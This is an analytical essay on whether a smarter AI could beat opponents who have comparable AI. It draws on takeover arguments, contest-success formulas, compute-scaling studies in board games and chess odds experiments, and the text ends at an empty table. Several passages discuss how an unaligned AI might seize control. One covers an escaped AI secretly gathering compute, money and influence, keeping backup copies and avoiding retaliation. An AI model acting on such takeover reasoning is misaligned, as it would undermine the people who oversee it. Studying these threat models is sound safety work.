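# Whether a more intelligent AI can defeat equally capable opponents

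## What does it mean for an intelligence advantage to be bounded?

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over the world against the wishes of the people who built them. Researchers have argued about this possibility since at least 2008. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, divides the risk into two parts: advanced AI might have the wrong goals, and it might be able to overpower humanity. The second part usually rests on the claim that an AI more intelligent than its opponents would beat them. A common reply is that such an AI could outdo people at work nobody resists, like proving a theorem or designing a bridge, but could not beat opponents who have advanced AI of their own. On this view, the AI's intelligence advantage, meaning its superiority in reasoning, planning, learning and invention, is bounded.

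An AI can be smarter than humans and still be matched by its opponents, because the two statements compare it with different groups. Let *A* be the AI's ability, *H* the ability of people today working without comparable machines, and *O* the ability of whoever opposes the AI when it acts, including all the AI they can bring. "Smarter than humans" means that *A* is greater than *H*, and "matched by its opponents" means that *A* and *O* are about equal. Both can be true even if *A* is enormously greater than *H*.

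In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) calls human-level capability a moving target because people become more capable as their tools improve. In her example, an AI agent that made pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who could use image generators. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also treats capability as relative in *Superintelligence* (2014). He says an agent has a "superpower" in an activity such as hacking or strategy only if it substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined at that activity, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. An AI could therefore be a better hacker than any living person and still lack the hacking superpower.

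### Intelligence, power and goals

Some of the disagreement about takeover comes from the word "intelligence". Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses it for a loose cluster of abilities: planning, learning, communicating, deducing, and remembering. He adds in a footnote that he does not mean anything as broad as "achieving objectives". This exclusion matters because if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals, "the more intelligent side wins" would be close to true by definition, and useless as a forecast.

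In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent man in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had defined power instead. Heads of state get their way largely because many people accept their authority and work with them. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire.

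Those examples show that intelligence and power don't always go together, but not how weakly the two are connected. As one reader commented under the post, intelligence may still contribute strongly to power even if extreme power also depends on charisma and risk tolerance. Another reader noted that a single AI can copy itself and share memories, so one system might have the advantages Patel credits to whole societies.

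Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, define intelligence through two kinds of work, prediction and steering, in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Prediction is anticipating what will happen, and steering is bringing about chosen outcomes. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this definition merges understanding with acting and so builds the conclusion into the premise. An economist, for example, can understand markets without directing them.

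The objection is slightly too strong, because a system can be good at steering without shaping the world. One of the supplement's own examples is Stockfish, a chess program that steers chessboards better than any person and steers nothing else. But chess gives both players the same pieces, so a win is good evidence of skill. Outside chess, how far someone steers events also depends on their resources. A definition that measures intelligence by results will therefore attribute to intelligence some results that came from money or high office.

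It is clearer to define power separately from intelligence, as the ability to bring about outcomes. Intelligence contributes to power, and so do resources, position and allies. Carlsmith similarly describes power as the sort of thing that helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives.

Goals are also separate from ability. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that two minds that predict well will tend to agree about the facts, because there is only one reality to check predictions against, but two minds that steer well may steer toward opposite outcomes. Opposing generals, for example, can have similar skill. An AI is aligned if its goals fit those of the people it serves and unaligned if they conflict, and a very able system could be either.

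In the reply to the takeover argument, capability parity means that the AI systems on opposing sides of a contest are roughly equal in what they can do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses "parity" differently, for the point at which AI systems contribute as much research effort as human researchers do.

### The takeover argument in four lines

Stripped down, the argument runs like this:

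1. An AI seeks power that people do not want it to have.
2. It is more intelligent than those who would stop it.
3. In a contest, the more intelligent side wins.
4. So the AI takes control.

The published versions are more detailed and differ considerably in confidence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms humans in nearly every domain of interest. This supplies line 2 as long as the opponents are unaided humans. Yudkowsky and Soares are the most certain. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives their core claim as the view that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Carlsmith breaks the case into six premises: (1) by 2070 it becomes feasible to build capable AI systems that plan and that understand what power would do for them; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) safe versions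 are much harder to make than unsafe ones that look attractive; (4) some of the unsafe ones seek power in damaging ways; (5) this scales until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. He estimated the probability that all six are true at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to over 10% in May 2022.

The contest between an AI and its opponents is part of Carlsmith's fifth premise, and he does not assume that the AI would win. He writes that the success of a bid for power depends on both the system's absolute capability and the opposition it faces, which may include other AI. He warns against sliding from "better than human" to "arbitrarily capable". A system that outperforms the best individual worker need not outperform the best human organisation, especially one that has aligned AI of its own. The national-security publication Lawfare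 makes a related complaint in its review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which it says leaves open, among other questions, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

People often support Line 3 by arguing that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because of intelligence rather than muscle. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. Grace adds that elephants do not rule gnats, but this example seems weak because elephants aren't trying to rule gnats. Her better evidence is that people with an IQ of 130 apparently earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a real advantage but far short of domination. This is weaker evidence about intelligence gaps much larger than any between two people.

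The change in the standard of comparison described above is easy to miss in line 2. The argument is valid only if "those who would stop it" are the same people in line 2 as in the contest in line 3. Evidence that an AI beats unaided humans supports line 2 when the defenders are unaided humans. If the defenders have AI, a new comparison has to include it.

### Three claims that "bounded" can mean

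People who call an AI's advantage bounded may mean any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The *ceiling claim* is that beyond some level of ability, more intelligence adds little or nothing to results, whoever the opponent is. Grace discusses this in terms of "headroom". Nobody can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, however clever they are. She suggests forks are already about 95% as good as they can be. In chaotic systems the limit comes from complexity, so an AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. She guesses that many important tasks have a lot of headroom, but regards the question as open.

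*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky) treats the returns to using intelligence to make more intelligence as the key issue in whether machines could improve themselves to far beyond human level. Those returns could be high even if intelligence gave only a limited advantage in a particular contest. For example, a vastly improved machine could still only draw at tic-tac-toe against an opponent who plays correctly.

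The *gap claim* is that only the difference between opponents' abilities matters, not their absolute level. In a simple version, ability scores of 10 against 9 give the same odds as 1,000 against 999. Grace's example is a courtroom where incredible virtual prosecutors face incredible virtual defence attorneys and everything stays as it was. This can happen even if there is no ceiling on how much ability helps. Each side gains from every improvement until the other matches it, so a contest can seem to offer endless room for gains to each competitor but none to the two together.

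The *pace claim* is that opponents will keep up. This is a forecast about who will have which systems and when, so logic alone can't establish it. Carlsmith expects a world with advanced AI to have much better means of detecting and resisting dangerous AI, some of them built on AI. He also notes that if capabilities rise very fast, a small lead in time may become a large lead in ability.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates, from trends as of early 2025, that total AI research effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year after it matched the human total, with about 10-fold coming from running models more efficiently and 2.5-fold from more hardware. Suppose two rivals both grow at that rate, one trailing the other by a fixed time. The trailing rival would have about three quarters of the leader's research effort if it were one month behind, and one fifth if it were six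 months behind. These ratios are not odds of winning, since research effort is not the same as the ability to win a fight, but they show how closely a trailing rival would have to follow for the pace claim to hold.

The reply to the takeover argument normally needs both the gap claim, that only the gap between the leader and the defenders matters, and the pace claim, that the defenders keep up. If the gap claim is true but the defenders fall behind, the leader wins, perhaps with a lead large enough for what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Showing that the defenders keep up isn't enough either, because an equally capable defender might still not survive. If the ceiling claim is true, rivals don't have to match the leader at every stage, because they catch up once the leader can't improve further, provided that they reach the ceiling before the contest is over.

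### Equal in what?

If the opponents do keep pace, the two sides are equal in intelligence but may still be unequal in resources and position. Resources are things a side can spend or lose, such as soldiers, money, computing power, and factories. Position is a side's situation when the contest begins, including the ground it holds, the authority other people grant it, what it has access to, and whether its opponent knows it is there.

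Suppose two equally skilled generals are at war. One holds a fortress with 1,000 soldiers, and the other has 10,000 in the field outside. To predict who will win, we need to know how much the walls help the defenders, because the generals' equal skill doesn't settle it. If each defender fights as well as three attackers (the numbers are invented), the garrison is equivalent to 3,000 soldiers, and the attacker is still more than three times as strong. If each defender fights as well as ten attackers, the sides are equal. At twenty, the garrison is twice as strong as the attacker.

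Suppose a general is defending a fortress against an army ten times as strong, and that walls and superior skill each multiply the defender's strength. If the walls multiply it by eight, a 25% advantage in skill makes the sides equal. If the walls multiply it by only three, the defender must be more than three times as skilled as the attacker. The same intelligence advantage can therefore decide a contest or make no visible difference, depending on how close the sides' resources and positions already were. But skill may not work as a multiplier at all. The attacking general can wait for the defenders to run out of food instead of storming the walls, and the walls would then be of little use.

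In a single battle each general has a fixed number of troops, but over a long war the more intelligent one might recruit more or find allies. The takeover argument relies on something like this, and Grace separates two theories that it tends to blend. In the first, if Charlotte starts with more overall control than David, her share grows. In the second, if Charlotte starts with more intelligence, she ends up with the larger share even if David started with more control. The second theory would have to be true for an unaligned AI that starts with little control to take over, and Grace knows of no good reason to believe it.

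An AI that has escaped its developer could be as intelligent as the systems hunting it but short of nearly everything else. Carlsmith lists what it would have to acquire, including computing power, money, human labour and social influence, much of which is hard to gather in secret. The AI would have some advantages, since it could keep backup copies of itself, would not fall ill from a biological weapon, and might have no "return address" for retaliation. But the world's infrastructure exists mainly for human use, which favours people.

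Capability parity differs from defensive parity, in which defenders with comparable AI can prevent or survive an advanced AI's attacks. Defenders with somewhat worse AI might hold out if they had most of the world's computers and the legal authority to switch machines off. Capability parity also differs from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one.

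A standoff among equally matched AIs also doesn't guarantee that people keep control. Many unaligned systems could compete with one another, with none dominant, and still exclude humans from power. Carlsmith again uses the example of chimpanzees, which are not in charge even though no single human institution rules the world.

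## How does winning a contest differ from automating a task?

In a contest, such as a lawsuit, one party's success depends on another's failure, and both adapt. A lawyer who becomes ten times better at preparing cases may win no more of them, because opposing lawyers may have improved just as much. Designing a bridge is an unopposed task, meaning that nobody adapts to make the worker fail. An engineer who learns to design bridges ten times faster finishes ten times as many designs, however fast other engineers work.

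Economists use different formulas for tasks and contests. A production function gives the output that a worker or firm gets from its inputs. A contest success function gives each side's chance of winning from the strengths of both sides. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) points out that a contest yields a probability of winning instead of a definite quantity of output, and that a player's chance rises with the player's own effort and falls with everyone else's.

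### Tullock's formula

The most commonly used contest success function carries the name of the economist Gordon Tullock, who applied it in 1980 to rent-seeking, the competition for favours such as a government licence. For two sides it is

*p* = *x*ʳ / (*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ)

where *p* is the first side's chance of winning, *x* is that side's strength, *y* is its opponent's strength, and *r* is a positive number that sets how much relative strength matters. Economists usually measure strength as effort or spending. In a contest between AI systems it would have to cover everything a side brings, including computers, money and allies as well as intelligence.

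If *x* and *y* are equal, each side wins half the time, whatever the value of *r*. If both sides then become ten times as strong, every term in the formula grows by the same factor, which cancels, so each side's chance of winning stays at 50%. On an unopposed task, the same tenfold improvement would finish the work in a tenth of the time. This arithmetic explains Grace's courtroom example.

When the sides are unequal, the exponent *r* determines how much the stronger side's advantage raises its chance of winning. A side twice as strong as its opponent wins 67% of the time at *r* = 1, since 2/(2 + 1) ≈ 0.67, and 97% of the time at *r* = 5, since 2⁵ = 32 and 32/(32 + 1) ≈ 0.97. The table gives the stronger side's chance of winning for some other values.

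| Stronger side's edge | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 5 | *r* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1 | 51% | 52% | 62% | 87% |
| 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 10 to 1 | 76% | 91% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Jia and colleagues describe the exponent *r* as a measure of noise. When *r* is close to zero, the contest is nearly a lottery, and as *r* grows without limit, the stronger side always wins. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) places the Lanchester equations, a classic model of combat, at that upper extreme. In those equations, the larger force, adjusted for how well it fights, is certain to win.

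Opponents therefore have to be more closely matched in some contests than in others to count as "equally capable". Suppose a defender wants to keep a stronger attacker's chance of winning at or below 60%. The attacker can be up to 50% stronger at *r* = 1, but only 8% stronger at *r* = 5 and 2% stronger at *r* = 20.

*r* is hard to measure even in past contests, so any value for a future contest between AI systems is a guess. Researchers can't observe effort directly, so some studies of war have used casualties or troop numbers instead. Jia and colleagues note that morale and logistics can't be measured at all. Rival formulas also tend to fit the same data about equally well.

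### Does the ratio matter, or the difference?

Tullock's formula depends on the ratio of the two strengths. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative that depends on the difference between them:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*k*(*y* − *x*)))

Here exp is the exponential function, and *k* plays roughly the same role as *r* in Tullock's formula. Equal sides still each win half the time. This version fits the gap claim's example, in which the odds are the same at 10 against 9 as at 1,000 against 999. In Tullock's formula with *r* = 1, the stronger side's chance would instead fall from 52.6% to 50.03%.

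The choice of formula matters most for a defender who keeps up imperfectly. If a defender always has 90% of the attacker's strength, then under Tullock's formula with *r* = 1, the attacker wins 52.6% of the time, however strong both become. Under the difference formula with *k* = 0.04, one of the values in Hirshleifer's paper, the attacker wins 60% of the time with 100 units of strength against 90, and 98% of the time with 1,000 against 900.

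Taking logarithms of strength turns the ratio formula into the difference formula, so choosing between them is partly a choice of scale. Unlike soldiers or dollars, intelligence has no natural unit, so any scale for it has to be constructed. Chess ratings, for example, are constructed so that equal differences mean equal expected scores. The claim that one AI is "10% more intelligent" than another has no clear implication for a contest unless it specifies the scale.

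Hirshleifer also thought the two formulas suited different circumstances. The ratio version fits something like an open battlefield with full information, where a side that commits nothing loses everything. The difference version fits contests with hiding places, poor information and a winner who gets tired, so the loser may keep something. In one of his worked examples, the side that values the prize less gives up without a fight and still keeps about 7% of it, though he allows *p* to mean either a share of the prize or a chance of winning all of it. Whether people would keep a share after losing to an AI is a separate question from who would win.

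Both formulas can give one side an advantage. Jia and colleagues describe versions that multiply each side's strength by a weight, which can represent the effect of the general's fortress walls. If the walls triple the defender's strength, an otherwise equal attacker wins 25% of the time at *r* = 1.

### What a small lead is worth

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a model of competition between AI developers to examine when a lead lasts. In the model, an AI's performance depends on how much its developer spends on computing power for training and how much performance each dollar buys. Each dollar buys more performance over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

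As efficiency rises, more developers can afford any given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Each developer also gets more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore reach new capabilities first, and by the time others reach them, the biggest spenders have usually reached more advanced ones.

A performance ceiling changes this pattern. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving little to gain. Sometimes the limit is practical. A voice assistant that only has to recognise a fixed list of commands gets no more useful when it learns rarer words. Once the leader reaches a ceiling, better efficiency no longer helps it much, but it still helps the developers behind it catch up. Even then, Pilz and colleagues note, a developer with more computers can run more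 copies of an equally good model, or run them faster.

Another of their examples, a filter that detects harmful phrases, is less convincing. They suggest that a fairly weak language model may already catch most such phrases, leaving little room for improvement. That is plausible if nobody tries to evade the filter. But people who want to get past it will change their wording, and a better filter will then be useful again.

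In zero-sum competition, by contrast, value comes only from beating an opponent, and Pilz and colleagues expect that a leader may collect outsized rewards even if its model is only marginally better. They also describe winner-takes-all effects, which can keep a leader dominant after its performance advantage has gone. For example, early profits may let it operate at a larger scale, or it may build its AI into products that customers find hard to leave, as Google was doing in 2023 with its chatbot, then called Bard. In the terms used earlier, the leader has turned a temporary intelligence advantage into resources and position. Pilz and colleagues drew their curves to illustrate these ideas and made no claim about the actual slopes, so we can't use the curves to estimate how large the effects are.

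In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues more broadly that small advantages matter. The essay answers the writer Ramez Naam and others, who argue from computational complexity, the study of how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. For many problems, the work grows so steeply that a much more powerful AI could solve only slightly larger ones. Naam and the others infer that the AI would gain only slightly more in the real world, but Gwern denies that this follows. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, an investor who does 1% better each year can make a fortune, and a shipping company that removes the last 1–2% of waste from its routes gains a major advantage over its rivals.

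Of these examples, only the horse race is clearly a case of a high exponent. The investor benefits from compounding. Someone who earns 8% a year instead of 7% has about a third more money after thirty years, which is a vast sum for a large fund but doesn't give it control of the market. The shipping company benefits from thin margins. If it spends $97 for every $100 it takes in, cutting costs by $1.50 raises its profit by half, even if no rival changes anything. Gwern also argues that people differ little in absolute ability but end up with very different wealth and careers. The earnings figures that Grace cites suggest a less steep relationship, at least for income.

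Gwern's stronger point is that small advantages add up over many decisions, while luck averages out. In Tullock's formula with *r* = 1, a side with a 2-to-1 edge wins a single round 67% of the time, a best-of-five series 79% of the time, and a best-of-21 series 94% of the time. A long series of noisy contests can therefore be nearly as decisive as one contest with a high *r*. This calculation assumes that the rounds are independent and that the loser of one round gets to play the next. If an AI's operators switch it off after its first failed attempt, its advantage cannot accumulate over later rounds.

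If small advantages do decide contests, defenders who are only roughly matched with an AI could lose to it. An AI that is slightly ahead in intelligence but slightly behind in everything else could lose just as easily.

### Trading, lawsuits, sales and patents

Most competitive work mixes contests with unopposed tasks. A trader can study a company without the company's sales changing in response, so the analysis is largely unopposed. Making money from the analysis is a contest, because the trader has to buy before other people reach the same conclusion. Pilz and colleagues give algorithmic trading as an example of zero-sum competition, since a slight speed advantage lets a trader exploit tiny market inefficiencies. If every fund got the same faster system, prices would adjust sooner, but no fund would gain an advantage over the others.

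In a lawsuit, a legal team can search for relevant precedents unopposed, but it has to persuade the judge while the other side argues against it. A more intelligent team with a bad case may still lose to a competent team with a good one. In some of the models that Jia and colleagues review, the side arguing for the truth has an edge because it can produce better evidence for the same money.

Sales work is a contest when a company uses AI to take customers from a rival. If the company instead finds people who would otherwise have bought nothing, the market grows and the rival may lose nothing. Pilz and colleagues make a similar point about trading, law and entertainment, saying that leaders may take an outsized share of these markets but that the markets can also grow.

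Research is usually unopposed, but a prize for the best result turns it into a contest. In one model that Jia and colleagues describe, several firms run experiments, each experiment produces an idea of random value, and the firm with the best idea gets a patent. Every experiment is equally likely to produce the best idea, so a firm that runs two thirds of the experiments wins two thirds of the time, which is Tullock's formula with *r* = 1. Running more experiments doesn't make a rival's experiments worse, and the firms are opponents only because there is one patent. If a more intelligent AI also had better ideas on average, counting experiments would understate its chance of winning.

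### How unopposed work becomes strength in a contest

The patent race points to the main objection to relying on matched opponents. Much of a side's strength comes from research and production before the contest starts, and this work is largely unopposed. Jia and colleagues say that effort in a contest is often itself the output of a production function. In a war, for example, each side's military capacity comes from labour and arms, and the arms are made from other inputs. Rai and Sarin (2007), in *Generalized Contest Success Functions*, extend the standard formulas to contestants who make several types of investment at once. An AI that is very good at research or manufacturing could therefore strengthen its side without outwitting its opponents.

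Suppose two countries start with equal armies and equally good AI commanders, but for a year before the war, only one has an AI that makes its weapons factories more productive. That country enters the war three times as strong as the other and wins 75% of the time at *r* = 1 and 99.6% of the time at *r* = 5. If both countries have the factory AI for that year, each wins 50% of the time. The reply to the takeover argument can withstand this objection only if the opponents also match the AI's side in research and production early enough.

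AI can improve very quickly at tasks where it has no opponent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test that the company gives to each new version of its AI model, Claude. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Nobody alters the code to make this harder. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

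Anthropic reported these results about its own product, and it cautions against reading them as the speedup in real training runs, because the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Speeding up one step also speeds up the whole project by less. If that step had taken half of a project's time, making it 52 times faster would not quite double the project's speed. If it had taken 90%, the project would go about 8.5 times faster. Anthropic says it has already run into this limit because human code review has become a bottleneck. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

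Even a fourfold gain would matter a great deal in a contest if only one side had it. But Anthropic's numbers compare Claude with earlier versions of Claude and with people working without AI, not with a rival developer's models, which may have improved just as quickly. The numbers are evidence of how fast unopposed work can accelerate, but they don't measure the size of a lead over opponents.

Pilz and colleagues mention that such a lead might widen if AI models became good enough at research on chips and algorithms. The leading developers could then use them to get still more performance from each dollar, and those with the best models would gain the most. Whether that kind of lead grows or shrinks depends on how quickly the results spread.

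Rivals can also interfere with work that began unopposed. Pilz and colleagues note that competitors and governments may try to steal a leading model's parameters (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), which would let them have the model without paying for the research. A government that sees a hostile arms build-up can cut off supplies or attack the factories. Production is most likely to give one side a decisive material lead if it is fast or secret enough to finish before anyone responds.

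## How much does superior skill buy in games?

Games are the best place to measure how much an advantage in skill helps against an opponent who is also trying to win. Two chess players start with the same pieces and can't bring in more, so the better player usually wins through skill rather than greater resources. Players also meet thousands of times under the same rules and record the results.

### The Elo scale

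Arpad Elo, a physicist, devised the scale that chess federations use to measure skill. Each player has a rating. A player whose rating is *d* points above the opponent's has an expected score per game of

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, so an expected score of 60% over ten games could mean six wins and four losses, or two wins and eight draws. Equal players (*d* = 0) each expect 50%, because 10⁰ = 1. With a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, and 1/1.32 gives 76%. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 1/1.01, or 99%. If a 400-point lead means a player is ten times as strong, the rating formula is the same as Tullock's with *r* = 1.

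The first 400 Elo points of lead add 41 percentage points to a player's expected score, and the next 400 add only eight. A player who already wins nearly every game can therefore keep improving for years with almost no effect on results against the same opponent. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, gives ratings of about 2200 for a chess master, 2853 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, and 3549 for the program Stockfish 14. At those ratings, Carlsen's expected score against Stockfish would be less than 2%.

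Small edges matter much more over a long match. Suppose there are no draws and a player wins 60% of games, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points. That player wins a best-of-101 match about 98% of the time. The chance falls to about 84% for a player who wins 55% of games and to 58% for one who wins 51%, so a very small edge gives only a modest advantage even over a hundred games.

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a tournament for chess programs, ends each season with a 100-game match. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish won in 2026 for the twelfth season in a row. Uski (2026) gives the score as 59–41 in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, a forum thread where another member listed the earlier finals. The losers of those twelve matches scored from 40.5 to 48 points, so Stockfish won every title with leads equivalent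 to roughly 14 to 67 rating points.

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an essay on AI risk, argues that an AI could take power from humanity merely by making slightly better decisions, more consistently, than any group of people opposing it. It uses the team video game Dota 2 as an example, estimating that 1,500 extra rating points give a player's team 3-to-1 odds of winning, and that the best players are about eight such steps above average, so the odds multiply to 3⁸, or 6,561 to 1. But eight steps is a huge gap, and a team one step ahead still loses a quarter of its games. The example is therefore better evidence that large advantages are overwhelming than that slight ones are.

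### What more computing power buys

Ratings measure how often the stronger player wins, but not how much computation it takes to become stronger. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 AI models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the size of the models and the length of training. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns a game by playing against itself. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the models during training and had them play each other about 700 million times. To set the top of the rating scale, he also had the best ones play against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

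Above a minimum level, each tenfold increase in compute (the amount of calculation used in training) raised a model's rating by about 500 points, until it reached perfect play. Jones's summary is that a player needs about twice its opponent's compute to win two thirds of the time. The fitted slope gives slightly higher win rates, about 70% with twice the compute and 95% with ten times. Strength rose smoothly, without sudden jumps that might have indicated a key insight.

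Jones compares the result to a toy model in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. This is the patent race described earlier with random numbers in place of ideas, so a player with twice its opponent's compute wins two thirds of the time. Jones suggests that Hex might work the same way, with each player having a pool of strategies whose size depends on its compute, but he says the match could be a coincidence.

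The toy model implies a gain of exactly 400 rating points for each tenfold increase in compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this slope as a reference for AI agents built on language models. An agent that only makes more independent attempts and keeps the best one gains 400 points per tenfold increase, so a steeper slope means the agent uses extra compute more effectively than it would by repeating attempts.

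Other games give different slopes. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) summarises a study by Neumann and Gros, which found that performance scales with compute with an exponent of about 0.55 in Connect Four and Pentago, another game of lining up pieces. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that these curves describe playing strength in the sense used in Tullock's formula, so twice the compute would win about 59% of the time in those games, and ten times the compute about 78%. In chess, *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a discussion among Stockfish's testers, includes a 1,000-game match between two copies of the program, one of which searched twice as many positions per move. That copy won 416 games, lost 122 and drew 462, scoring about 65%.

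If we treat compute as a side's strength, the exponent *r* in Tullock's formula is about 1.25 for Hex and 0.55 for the other two board games, far below the values at which the stronger side always wins. As described earlier, a rival one month behind has about three quarters of the leader's research effort, and a rival six months behind has one fifth. If research effort affected the odds of winning as strongly as compute does in Hex, the leader would beat the first rival 59% of the time and the second 88% of the time.

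Nobody knows whether a real conflict between AI systems would have a similar slope. There is little evidence even for games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which studies AI trained on a single-player game, says that few studies of this kind exist. For two-player games, it cites one by Jones and one by Neumann and Gros.

Jones also found that a model can make up for less training by using more compute during play. On the 9×9 board, a model trained with ten times as much compute as another could match its strength with about one fifteenth of the compute during play. A defender with a somewhat worse model and many more computers might therefore keep up by running the model for longer on each decision.

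### Draws and perfect play

In Jones's graphs, extra compute adds nothing once a model plays perfectly. Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven and widened the gap between random and perfect play by about 500 rating points.

Unlike Hex, many games can end in a draw, and in some of them perfect play by both sides always leads to one. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved this for checkers in 2007, so no machine, however intelligent, can beat a checkers player who makes no mistakes. Nobody has solved chess. Kominek calls it a known certainty that the normal starting position is a draw in *Chess is a draw*, a post on a computer-chess forum, but that claim rests on overwhelming evidence, not a mathematical proof.

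Matches between programs fit Kominek's view. In *HERT book is drawish*, a forum member played versions of Stockfish against themselves from balanced openings. Stockfish 11 drew 71% of its 500 games, and the newer Stockfish 16.1 drew 94%. Both matches were between equals, so the increase in draws came from better play on both sides. White's advantage also shrank, from a score of 57% with the older version to 51% with the newer one.

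TCEC therefore starts its finalists from openings that favour one side and has each program play both colours. A contributor to *Question, how do you define balanced opening, unbalanced opening, advantageous opening* explains that the organisers do this because balanced openings at long time limits lead only to draws between the strongest programs. Even with the lopsided openings, 47% of the games in the Season 27 final were draws, according to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025). The test in which Stockfish got twice the search also used lopsided openings. The scores of around 60% in these matches come from positions that people selected to reveal a difference in skill.

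Draws matter for the takeover question because a defender may only need to avoid losing. *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) gives 35 wins for Stockfish, 18 for its opponent, Leela, and 47 draws. Leela lost the match but avoided defeat in 65 of the 100 games. If each game were an attempt to seize control, and a draw left things as they were, the weaker side would usually survive a single attempt.

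A defender as capable as its attacker might not survive many attacks. In the games between copies of Stockfish 16.1, each copy lost about 3% of the time. A defender with a 3% risk of losing to each attack has about a 54% chance of surviving twenty, if the attacks are independent and the attacker loses nothing by failing.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper on how AI performance grows with compute, notes that in a game without draws, a player's strength relative to a fixed opponent could in principle increase without limit. It also notes that chess programs, which can already beat any human, may keep improving as compute grows by many orders of magnitude. Further improvement matters only when they play other programs.

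### Playing without a queen

Chess also allows a direct test of skill against resources, because the stronger player can give odds by starting with some pieces missing. titotal, who estimates his own rating at about 1100, played Stockfish this way. In a normal game, the Elo formula gives him a chance of about one in 1.3 million.

titotal won nine games out of ten against Stockfish when it played without its queen. If a queen counts as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three and a pawn as one, he started with 39 points of material against Stockfish's 30. He tried to avoid blunders and traded pieces whenever he could. If each side loses twelve points, the totals become 27 and 18, and his advantage grows from 30% to 50%. Trading also leaves Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with.

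When Stockfish was missing two bishops, titotal won about half the games. When it was missing only a rook, he lost about 20 games before getting a draw, and played about 30 more before he won. A rook is nominally worth just one point less than two bishops, but it starts in a corner and does little until late in the game. By the time titotal could use his extra rook, he had usually lost most of his lead elsewhere. A resource that a defender can't bring into play in time may be worth much less than its nominal value.

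titotal was answering the argument that people obviously can't win against a superior opponent, so there is no point in discussing the details of a fight with a much smarter AI. An amateur can beat Stockfish, he writes, and all he needs is an extra queen. Several readers who commented on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It chooses moves on the assumption that the other player will reply perfectly, and no trick works against a perfect player, so it doesn't set the traps that a strong human would set for an amateur.

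Programs built for odds chess do much better. Several people, working independently of the regular Leela Chess Zero project, have adapted its open-source program, which learned by playing itself, to exploit human mistakes. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the idea with rock-paper-scissors. Choosing each option at random a third of the time is safe against anyone, but it gains nothing from an opponent who plays rock too often. Exploiting that habit requires playing paper more often, which a cleverer opponent could then punish. Leela's odds versions take similar risks. They avoid trades and keep the position complicated until the human makes a mistake.

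The table gives some of the results. The time is what the human had, with the extra seconds added after each move.

| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
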